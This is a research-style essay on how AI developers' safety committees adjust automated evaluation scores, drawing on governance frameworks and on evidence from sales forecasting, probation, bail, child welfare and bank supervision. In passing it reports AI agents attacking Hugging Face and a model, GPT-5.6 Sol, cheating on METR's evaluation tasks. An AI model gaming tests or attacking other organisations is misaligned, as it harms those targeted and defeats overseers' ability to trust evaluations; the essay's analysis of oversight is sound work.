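Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards, then recommends what to do. It has a fast track for urgent risks. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and can accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision.

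Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. Leadership could therefore remove a member who keeps objecting to releases by not renewing their term, without anyone overriding a recommendation. The board is formally a stronger check, but the framework doesn't require the board to review a model before release. Reversing a release won't undo harm that users have already caused.

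In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act and applies alongside the older document. The two can define catastrophic risk differently, so a committee may have to specify which definition its finding uses.

In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI was to halt development of any model at the Critical level, the highest, until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the document before a model reached that level. The rules for that level were still unfinished when it announced the rewrite, but it already had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the level for cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical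 capabilities* (2026) acknowledges.

OpenAI and the Financial Times also disagree about who prepares the evidence. Under the original plan, according to MediaNama, OpenAI's Preparedness team evaluated models and wrote the reports that supported recommendations to the advisory group. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Both agree that separate leaders now handle areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety. The arrangement matters for human changes to scores because somebody has to notice when lenient readings in different areas add up to a larger risk.

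In September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI calls this a goal rather than present practice and was still working on a framework to codify it. A safety case has no score to adjust, so if safety cases replace scores in these decisions, a numeric cap on adjustments could apply only to the test results that the safety case cites.

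OpenAI's 2025 framework makes the advisory group responsible for reviewing the reports on every deployment the framework covers, but the company wrote in a November 2026 blog post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This may just be loose wording, since a blog post is a less careful document than a framework. If it isn't, OpenAI can choose which decisions the group sees.

Google's framework requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release of a model that has reached one of the framework's capability levels, or before a high-risk internal use in some categories. The section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a route for escalating problems, but it doesn't identify the body that accepts the risk or anyone who could reverse that decision. This makes it hard for outsiders to check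 whether a change that needed approval received it from the right people.

Anthropic did better than its competitors at naming a person responsible for risk. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for documenting a position similar to an executive risk officer, a senior person in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the frameworks above, weakened an earlier commitment to pause. This leaves a risk officer without a required pause to enforce. The index, which the nonprofit compiles with independent experts, recommends that Anthropic restore the commitment and replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

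Developers can also use their discretion to hold a model back. OpenAI said in its November post that it holds models back when they need more time to meet its safety standards, and named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model is weak evidence about limits on human adjustments, because the stated reason doesn't make clear whether the model missed a fixed threshold or people saw mixed results and chose to be careful. A cap on lenient adjustments would have mattered only if someone had wanted to release the model anyway. OpenAI also reported the decision only a few months after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, when a bad release would have been unusually embarrassing. We can infer little from it about what the same people would do in a quieter year with a competitor about to launch.

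### Whether this much discretion is justified

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave OpenAI a C+ for its safety framework. The override applies to the group's advice, which may itself depart from the automated score. The recommendation addresses a conflict of interest, because the person responsible for the company's revenue also decides whether its product is too dangerous to sell.

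Taken literally, though, it would still let leadership choose the group's members, and it would prevent leadership from being stricter than its advisers. If the group recommended release, the chief executive would have to go ahead despite any doubts. A one-way rule avoids the second problem by letting leadership refuse a release that the group supports but not approve one that the group opposes. Members would also need terms that leadership can't end or decline to renew because of how they voted.

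The criticism extends to the rest of the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and the frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

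Those percentages rate companies' written frameworks, not their practices. A company may run careful reviews despite having a vague framework, or ignore a precise one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the scoring involves judgement. The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding, and few people would expect such a young industry to meet it.

A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Copying the best practices there would score 75%, while the median is 20%. Immature science is a weak excuse for this gap, because a company doesn't need better science to name the person who can stop a release.

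Companies may have a legal reason to stay vague. California's law SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. A regulator could check a promise never to adjust a score by more than five points more easily than a promise to use holistic judgement. Stelling and colleagues describe the law without drawing this conclusion, but the incentive seems clear. Companies may therefore not adopt numeric caps voluntarily, even if caps work well.

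A company could also remove a published cap by revising the document that contains it. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and leadership approves them, so the people bound by a cap could remove it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. A cap that a company can rewrite during the week of a launch might make it reconsider an adjustment but couldn't prevent one. The cap would be harder to avoid if changes took effect only after a delay, or couldn't apply to models already under test.

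The case for discretion is that the tests often aren't reliable enough to dictate decisions. Google argues that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic under such uncertainty. OpenAI's history supports this view. Its 2023 framework made release depend on a model's score after safeguards were applied. The 2025 version replaced this with a broader assessment of each safeguard, and OpenAI's change log called the old method of rerunning capability tests on the protected model flawed. A tight commitment to the 2023 scores would have tied OpenAI to a measurement it later rejected.

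A committee that could adjust METR's 11.3-hour result by at most 10% would have had to report a figure between about 10 and 12.5 hours, even though METR's view was that the test hadn't produced a robust measurement at all. A cap assumes that the automated score is roughly right and that people should only refine it. When the test has failed, a small adjustment would only make a bad score look as if people had approved it, so the committee needs a way to declare the test invalid and get other evidence.

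That is a good argument against a cap on every test, but a much weaker one for the discretion companies have now. When a judge model has known error rates and the evaluator has a human sample, a committee has little need to move the score by twenty points on instinct. When the test has failed, a company can still say in advance what counts as failure, who may declare it, and whether the model must wait in the meantime. METR showed that an evaluator can be open even then by publishing three incompatible results, its standard rule, and its reasons for trusting none of the results.

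The case for judgement also depends on people judging well. OpenAI's framework uses deeper research to check whether its automated tests were right, but it has no comparable procedure for checking the Safety Advisory Group's past decisions. Google can reopen an assessment based on evidence from deployed models, including incidents. That evidence could show that Google wrongly judged a model safe, but not that it wrongly held one back, because a model that was never deployed can't produce it.

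## Whether human changes make model scores more accurate

Researchers in other fields have checked whether models' scores or people's revisions of them were more accurate. They could do this because they later learned the actual outcome, such as a shop's sales or whether police arrested somebody again. None of these studies involved an AI safety evaluation. In most of them, human changes made the scores less accurate on average. Some changes helped, though, and one group of child-welfare workers often disregarded faulty scores before anybody had told them about the fault.

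### Sales forecasts

A company's sales forecasting meeting looks a lot like a review committee. Software predicts how much of each product the company will sell, and staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then agree on a final figure. They may know about a promotion that the software ignores. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected 66,068 of these forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer, along with the actual sales. Staff changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts at each manufacturer and about a tenth at the retailer. For the forecasts they changed, the errors as a percentage of actual sales were:

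| | Average error, software | Average error, staff | Median error, software | Median error, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, forecast raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast reduced both the median and the average error, at the retailer and at the manufacturers. Raising a forecast made both errors worse at the retailer. At the manufacturers, it improved the median error but worsened the average, which suggests that many increases helped a little but a minority of very bad ones outweighed the gain.

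Part of the gap between upward and downward adjustments comes from measuring error as a percentage of actual sales. A forecast far above actual sales can be off by several hundred percent, while one below them can't be off by more than 100%. Counting how often staff moved the forecast in the wrong direction avoids this problem, but the gap remains. The manufacturers' staff did so in 34% of increases and 28% of decreases, and the retailer's staff in 51% and 21%. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, the published version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) take this pattern as a sign of a general bias towards optimism.

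The size of a change also mattered. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast by more than the median amount, the direction was right 74% of the time, against 55% for smaller increases. At the retailer the figures were 61% and 36%, so the small increases did worse than chance. Large decreases were also in the right direction more often than small ones, but the difference was smaller. Fildes and colleagues suggest that people with firm information make large changes, while people with vague information hedge by making small ones. But the larger the change, the more the final forecast tended to overshoot.

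A cap would have mixed effects on changes like these. Suppose the software predicts 100 and sales turn out to be 110. Raising the forecast to 105 halves the error, raising it to 120 leaves the error unchanged, and raising it to 140 triples it. A cap of five would limit that last change to 105, making it an improvement. But if sales turned out to be 140, the same cap would block most of a correct change. The cap would also leave in place the small changes, which were in the wrong direction more often than larger ones.

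The retailer's staff doubled the software's error when they raised its forecasts, even though the software was poor and gave them more to correct. On those forecasts, the software's average error was 32.1%, compared with 27.6% for assuming that last week's sales would repeat, so staff had good reason to distrust it.

### Offender risk, hiring and bail

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to predict whether a person under their supervision will commit another crime. It turns 15 risk factors into a score from 0 to 18, and the score into one of four risk levels. An officer can override the level if a supervisor approves. In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues studied 259,571 people assessed between 2012 and 2017, and checked whether they were arrested again within two years.

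Officers overrode the level for 10.6% of these people, nearly always towards more dangerous. Almost half of the overrides relied on a policy for people convicted of sex offences, and 93% of those put the person in the highest level. Another 13,228 were discretionary, which required a written justification and comes closer to what a review committee does. Rearrest rates for the people with discretionary overrides were:

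| Risk level | Rearrested, grouped by the tool's level | Rearrested, grouped by the officer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| High | 18.8% | 21.7% |

The tool's levels separated these people better, although its figure for the highest level comes from only 32 people and the officers' figure for the lowest from 175. The AUC, a standard measure of this, is the chance that a randomly chosen person whom police arrested again has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person whom they didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Discretionary overrides lowered the AUC from 0.67 to 0.63. The sex-offence overrides lowered it from 0.66 to 0.51, because they left nearly everyone in that group with the same level.

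But a higher level also brings closer supervision. If that supervision prevented crimes, officers who had correctly raised someone's level would appear to have been wrong. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels. That argument doesn't work, since both figures describe the same people and had to match. An earlier study of 58,524 assessments, by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, is more helpful because it found that people with overrides had rearrest rates similar to those of others at their original level. The simplest reading is that the officers had not picked out riskier people, although the result would look the same if they had and supervision then brought the risk back down.

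Studies of the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a similar tool, mostly agree. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied about 26,000 people in Canada. Officers there overrode the tool for 35.1% of those convicted of sex crimes and 15.1% of the others, usually to a higher risk level, and its predictions got worse on every measure of reoffending, according to the review by Cohen and colleagues. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, on Ontario's version of the tool, reports that scores were overridden in 15.4% of cases, 94.1% of them upwards, and that predictions generally got worse.

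Excessive caution can't be the whole explanation. In *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, Guay and Parent (2018) studied 3,646 people in Canada. Officers lowered the risk level for 144 of them and raised it for only 93, but accuracy still fell among the people with overrides. The harm isn't always large. McCafferty's 2015 study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, which Cohen and colleagues also review, found a decline that was not statistically significant.

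Hiring managers are in a different position because their choices affect them directly. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs but let managers hire against its recommendations. The researchers measured how long new workers stayed, which matters in these jobs because workers spend much of their time in paid training. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who seemed to go against the test more often hired workers who left sooner. This compares managers rather than single decisions, so it can't show that any particular exception was a mistake. Managers may also have wanted something other than a long stay.

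Averages like these can hide people who are good at overriding. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, most of them no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Limiting all the judges equally would have prevented many bad decisions and also some of the best ones.

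When a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved if released. For the bail study, Angelova and colleagues therefore developed statistical methods to compare judges despite these missing outcomes.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The best evidence for letting people disagree with a score comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 it gave them software that rates each report's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child entering care reached 18, the software marked an investigation as mandatory, although a worker could still decline one with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the fault had fed some wrong inputs, often zeros, into the calculation. Most of the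 resulting scores were slightly off, but some were badly wrong.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that workers saw on 11,802 reports with the scores they should have seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They were about as likely to investigate a truly high-risk report when its displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct.

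That comparison would prove little if the tool were bad, because it treats the tool's own corrected score as the truth, but the investigations provided a separate check. In the same 11-to-15 range, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low and to 15% of the others they visited.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the software marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake, so they overrode the mistaken marks a little more often but still followed most of them. At lower scores, they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

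The workers could catch the fault because they had heard the call and could look up the correct records in the county's database. They had also done the job for years without a score. The software gave only a number, with no explanation that might have persuaded them to stop looking. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped, but their study was retrospective, so they couldn't vary the conditions to test this.

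The workers compensated for broken inputs, which doesn't show that they could do better than the tool when it was working properly. The tool also seems to have helped them, since the share of investigations that ended without services fell from 63% to 56% after it was introduced. The study does show that banning overrides would have been harmful while the fault lasted, and that requiring a supervisor's approval didn't stop workers from using their judgement.

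### Experiments with a limit on each change

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own mistakes are bigger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would keep using an imperfect model if they could change its answers a little. Participants predicted real school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and earned more money for smaller errors. They had the same nine facts about each student as a statistical model, and the experimenters told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

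In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own, 73% did.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the cap:

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
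|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Cutting the maximum adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to people's willingness to use the model. People also adjusted its forecasts by less than they were allowed to. All three groups that could adjust the forecasts predicted more accurately than the group that couldn't, because more of them used the model, whose forecasts were better than their own.

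A third experiment, with 818 people, shows more clearly how the changes affected accuracy. In a first paid round of ten forecasts, the experimenters assigned each participant a method at random. Participants then chose a method for a second round with the same pay. Those who changed the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, those who used the model alone by 18.2, those who changed it freely by 20.3, and those who ignored it by 24.5. The gap between 17.9 and 18.2 could be chance. People picked their own method in this round, so the groups may have differed in skill. But the experimenters assigned the capped and free options at random, and the people with the capped option did better overall.

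The cap prevented the loss of accuracy that unlimited changes caused, but there is no good evidence that the capped changes made scores more accurate than the model's own. Participants were no less satisfied with limited changes than with unlimited ones, which is encouraging for anyone introducing a cap.

The experiment's design, however, favours a tight cap because the participants had no information that the model lacked. They could change the model's forecasts by at most 10 percentiles, while its average error was 17.5, so somebody who knew a student's true rank often couldn't have entered it. The limit did no harm here because nobody knew the true ranks. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that a tight limit may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks, and they recommend repeating the research with professionals.

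The finding about willingness also applies only partly to safety committees. A committee that can override a score altogether might be less inclined to do so if it had some room to adjust the score. But the participants had at most a few dollars at stake and seem to have wanted some say in the result. An adjustment of two points may satisfy that wish, but it won't satisfy a committee that wants to release a model whose score is eight points short.

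### Information, feedback and incentives

In psychologists' stock example of a justified override, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula because the broken leg is decisive and the formula can't take it into account. The Allegheny workers who could see the correct records were in a similar position. In experiments that Fildes and colleagues review, people improved sales forecasts when they had reliable news of an event that the software didn't account for. Without such news, they often changed the forecasts anyway because they saw patterns in random variation.

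Many reasons for adjusting a score rely on information that seems new but that the score already includes. Federal probation officers most often justified discretionary overrides by citing substance abuse (25% of cases). Their risk assessment tool, the PCRA, already counts substance abuse, so an officer who raises the risk level for that reason counts it twice. A review committee could make the same mistake by lowering a safety score because some harmful responses were very alarming, when the formula had already counted them as failures. A leak of the test questions to the developer would be new information, because no formula applied to the responses could include it.

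Feedback helps less than one might hope. In an experiment described by Fildes and colleagues, Lim and O'Connor (1995) showed participants that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money, but the participants kept making them. The manufacturers' forecasters found out every month what had been sold, yet after a change in the wrong direction, 33% of their next changes were also in the wrong direction. Their overall rate was 32%, so there is no sign that they learned from the mistake.

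Feedback clearly helps identify who should have discretion. Identifying the best 10% of the bail judges required comparing their decisions with what happened afterwards. Selecting judges by confidence or seniority might have produced a quite different group.

Incentives affect which way people err. The sales staff were too optimistic about products that their own companies sold. Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier survey at a multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought that company politics influenced their forecasts. Probation officers erred towards rating people as too dangerous. This is plausibly because officers get more blame when a lightly supervised person commits a crime than when they supervise a harmless person too closely, though Cohen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

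Research on bail gives more direct evidence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often, but their decisions were not noticeably better, since the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

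A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that the recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge. A passing score might work the same way for a safety committee. Members with doubts could find it easier to accept the score than to argue for a stricter one, because they could put part of the blame on the score if something went wrong.

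### How far this applies to AI safety committees

The sales staff resemble a developer's safety committee more closely than anyone else in these studies. They changed a number in a meeting, inside a company that hoped for a particular answer, and their worst changes were those towards that answer. For a developer under pressure to launch, these would be changes that rate a model as safer. A committee's interests can also bias it towards harsher scores, particularly after a public failure.

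It would be harder for the AI committee to learn from experience whether its changes make scores more accurate. If it changed scores in the right direction 70% of the time, distinguishing it from a committee that guesses would take about 50 changes with known outcomes, at the usual statistical standards. At five changes a year, that would take ten years, during which the members, the tests and the models would all change. The bail researchers could also compare many judges, while a company usually has only one committee.

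Most of the outcomes that would show whether the committee's change made a score more accurate would never become known. If the company holds a model back, nobody sees what users would have done with it. If it releases the model and no disaster follows, the committee may have been right or lucky, since a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe could still produce good results for years.

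But some of a committee's claims are much easier to check than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where people could in principle establish the truth now, from predictions about the future. The claim that a grader was too strict is a diagnosis, which can be tested within days by having people grade a sample blind. The claim that a login requirement will deter attackers is a prediction, which may take months of use to test. Probation officers and bail judges were also predicting behaviour, so their poor record is better evidence about the second claim than the first.

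Committees may also know things that the score leaves out. For example, METR's evaluators knew that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on their tasks. Such knowledge justifies a large change to the score, or a decision that the test has failed. But someone has to read the responses and records to get it, as the Allegheny workers could. A committee that sees only a summary table and the developer's explanation is more like the experimental participants, who had no information beyond what the model used.

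The automated safety score may also be less accurate to begin with than the tools in these studies. Cohen and colleagues could compare the PCRA with later arrests, but few safety scores have a comparable record against real harm, and some judge models miss most of the unsafe responses they are given. The evidence that model scores are usually more accurate without people's changes is therefore weaker support for trusting a safety score. But a committee wouldn't necessarily improve a bad score. The retailer's staff had bad software, and when they raised its forecasts, they made them less accurate on average.

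Typical accuracy is also a poor guide when one mistake can matter more than all the others. At the manufacturers, raising forecasts improved the median error, but a few large mistakes worsened the average. If a committee made nine small corrections that helped and one change that led to the release of a dangerous model, its median error would also improve.

That is a reason to restrict changes that rate a model as safer more tightly than changes that rate it as more dangerous, but it is based on how much harm each kind of error does. The probation studies don't suggest that cautious changes are more accurate. Officers who moved people to a higher risk level usually made the predictions worse, and a committee that freely rated models as more dangerous could do the same. It would hold back some harmless models, and the company would have to decide how many it could accept to avoid releasing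 a dangerous one.

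## Numeric caps in bank supervision, credit rating and organ allocation

The US deposit insurer, euro-area bank supervisors, the credit rating agency Fitch and the US liver transplant system all calculate scores by formula and already publish limits on how far people may adjust them. The limits take different forms. For the two banking schemes, there are also records of how people have used this discretion.

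### Deposit insurance in the United States

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and charges riskier banks higher premiums. For banks with at least $10 billion in assets, it calculates a total score from 30 to 90, with higher scores for riskier banks. It may then raise or lower the score by up to 15 points, a quarter of the range, before converting it into a premium rate.

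The total combines a performance score, which measures the bank's finances and ability to withstand stress, with a loss severity score, which measures how much its failure could cost the insurance fund. Most inputs are financial ratios, but 30% of the performance score comes from the bank's CAMELS rating, a grade examiners give for its capital, management and other aspects of its condition. The starting score therefore already includes human judgement, and an official who raised it because a bank was badly managed could count the same fault twice.

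Under the *Assessment Rate Adjustment Guidelines for Large and Highly Complex Institutions* (Federal Register, 2011), the FDIC mainly considers information that the formula leaves out, such as lending practices, risk management or stress test results, and extreme ratios that the formula doesn't fully reflect. The formula converts each ratio to a score from 0 to 100, and all ratios beyond the same cut-off get the same score. The cut-offs roughly match the 10th and 90th percentiles for 2000 to 2009.

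In one hypothetical example from the guidelines, a bank's troubled assets amount to 198% of its capital and reserves. Banks get the worst score of 100 once this ratio reaches 100%, so a bank with about half the ratio would score the same. The scoring range runs from 7% to 100%, so this bank exceeds the top of the range by (198 − 100) / (100 − 7), or 105% of the range. The FDIC might raise its total score for that reason. The bank's earnings are also past their cut-off, but only by 3% of the range, which probably wouldn't justify a change. AI tests have a similar ceiling, since the score of a model that solves nearly every task doesn't measure how much further its abilities go.

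When the FDIC adjusts a score, it does so by at least five points, generally in steps of 5, 10 or 15. A commenter on the draft guidelines pointed out that people would disagree about the right size for an adjustment. The FDIC accepted that the process was partly subjective and argued that fixed sizes would leave less to disagree about. This argument explains the steps and the minimum. The 15-point maximum comes from regulations that the FDIC had adopted seven months earlier.

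A minimum size for adjustments discourages small corrections based on a vague feeling. In the sales forecasts that Fildes and colleagues studied, small changes were more likely than large ones to go in the wrong direction. But an official with good evidence that a score is three points too low also has to leave it alone.

The FDIC alone decides whether to adjust a bank's score, after consulting the bank's main federal regulator and the state supervisor. One commenter asked it to require the federal regulator's agreement. The FDIC refused, partly because it judges each bank against all other large banks and no other regulator has all their scores. Banks can request adjustments and appeal against unfavourable decisions. The FDIC gives a bank notice and reasons before raising its score, and reconsiders each adjustment every quarter.

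FDIC's *Large and Highly Complex Bank Total Score Adjustments* lists the adjustments in force in each of the 58 quarters from the second quarter of 2011 to the third quarter of 2025. Added together, they come to:

| Size of adjustment | Towards riskier | Towards safer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 214 | 73 |
| 10 points | 8 | 3 |
| 15 points | 4 | 0 |

These totals count each adjustment once for every quarter it lasts, so there were far fewer decisions than the totals suggest. Based on how often the quarterly number rose, as few as 18 decisions could account for the 214 five-point increases. The FDIC never had more than 11 adjustments in force at once.

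About 95% of the entries are at the five-point minimum, and just over 1% are at the 15-point maximum. All four 15-point entries are from 2023, one in each quarter, which is consistent with a single bank whose adjustment lasted all year. The FDIC didn't lower any bank's score by 15 points during the period.

The cap can rarely have prevented officials from making larger changes, although some may have proposed smaller ones because they knew about it. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and two other large banks failed within two months. The FDIC had not raised any large bank's score by more than five points in any quarter before 2023. It could have raised each score by at least ten more points, so the cap wasn't the reason if the FDIC underestimated the failed banks' risk.

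Three-quarters of the adjustments made a bank look riskier and cost it money. A safety committee inside an AI company should not be expected to show the same pattern. The FDIC has a reason to be strict because it has to pay when an insured bank fails, and banks have a reason to complain if it is too strict. The procedure gives banks advance notice of increases but not of reductions, which suits that conflict.

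The counts also can't show whether the adjustments made scores more accurate, because the FDIC doesn't name the banks or compare their adjusted scores with what later happened to them.

### Constrained judgement in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than 110 banking groups and reviews them every year, grading their risks from 1 (low) to 4 (high). For many risks, software produces a starting grade from financial indicators, and a team of ECB and national supervisors then adjusts it using what they know about the bank. The ECB calls this *constrained judgement* because the team may only move the grade within a set range.

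That range is usually described as one step better or two steps worse. ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2021* gives it as "+2/-1" for the automated grade of a bank's risk level. The sections on constrained judgement in ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2024* and *Supervisory methodology 2025* keep the principle but refer only to a "pre-defined range". The 2025 edition applies it to both the automated risk grades and the overall score. A limit therefore still exists, but it is unclear whether it is still one step better or two steps worse.

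That limit is looser than it sounds on a scale with only four grades:

| Automated grade | Grades the team may give |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 |

A team that starts from 2 can give any final grade. The limit rules out four of the 16 combinations of starting and final grade. Three of those four are large improvements, such as moving a bank from 4 to 2, so in practice the limit mainly stops teams from being very lenient to risky banks.

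The ECB has since added pluses and minuses to grades 2 and 3, which makes each step about a third of a grade. If "one step better" now meant a third of a grade instead of a whole one, the cap would be much tighter without any change in its wording. AI developers who use a few broad levels and later subdivide them would also have to decide whether a one-step cap refers to the original levels or the new subdivisions.

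The ECB justifies constrained judgement as a balance between keeping supervisors consistent across banks, through a common starting point, and letting them account for a bank's peculiarities. This justifies having some limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be wider in one direction. The ECB also tells its teams to work conservatively, "adopting a fair but tough approach", which fits with giving them more room to worsen a score than to improve it.

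For the overall score, a team may consider its knowledge of the bank, comparisons with similar banks, the state of the economy, the bank's plans for capital and liquidity (its ability to make payments when they are due), and the ECB's risk tolerance. The team must document its reasons.

Another rule uses the evidence to limit the direction of a change. When supervisors combine the level of a risk with their view of the bank's controls, they can keep or improve the grade if the controls are strong, and keep or worsen it if the controls are weak. An AI developer could apply a similar rule to safeguards: if testers had found a safeguard weak, a committee could keep or worsen the risk rating, but couldn't cite that safeguard as a reason to improve it.

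The ECB uses the results of a stress test to place each bank in a band of recommended extra capital. Supervisors then set each bank's figure, usually within the band, though they can go outside it in exceptional cases.

In 2023 an expert group that reviewed the whole process recommended "empowering supervisory judgement", according to a report published by the ECB (2023).

### How supervisors used their judgement

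In May 2026 Bobeică and Oprică, in *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, measured how much this judgement changes banks' overall scores. Both work at the ECB, which gave them access to confidential grades from 2016 to 2024. The overall score starts as the plain average of four grades, for the bank's business model, governance, capital and liquidity. Supervisors then set the final score, so the size of their judgement is easy to calculate:

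judgement = final score − average of the four grades

On average, changes in judgement accounted for 41% of the change in a bank's overall score when it improved from one year to the next, and 47% when it worsened. These averages leave out 2020, when the ECB simplified its review because of the pandemic. They also understate the role of judgement, since supervisors had already used some judgement to set the four grades.

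Judgement also made banks look riskier than the formula did, by roughly 0.16 of a grade on average. Across 981 yearly reviews, the overall score averaged 2.64, while the averages of the four grades imply a starting score of about 2.48. The difference is approximate because the data omit the pluses and minuses from the four grades.

To find out what drove the changes, Bobeică and Oprică fitted a regression to 474 year-on-year changes at 99 banks:

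change in judgement = β × changes in the four grades + γ × changes in grades for single risks + δ × changes in bank indicators + θ × changes in economic conditions + error

If β is negative for a grade, supervisors offset part of that grade's effect on the average. It was negative for all four:

| Grade | Weight in the average | Offset by judgement | Weight that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
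| Governance | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Capital | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| Liquidity | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.07 |

If a bank's liquidity grade worsens from 2 to 3 and nothing else changes, the average rises by 0.25. Supervisors typically use their judgement to smooth this change, offsetting 0.18 of it, so the final score rises by only 0.07. Bobeică and Oprică suggest that liquidity had so little effect because central banks kept banks well supplied with it during most of these years.

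Supervisors gave extra weight to credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay. The credit risk grade already influences the capital grade, but when it worsened by one, supervisors also added about 0.11 directly to the overall score. From 2021 they did this when downgrading a bank but not when upgrading it. Bobeică and Oprică think supervisors didn't want improvements elsewhere to hide a growing problem with loans. Averaging AI safety scores can hide problems in the same way. A model that became safer in eleven hazard categories but much more dangerous in the twelfth could get a better average, and a committee would be right to object.

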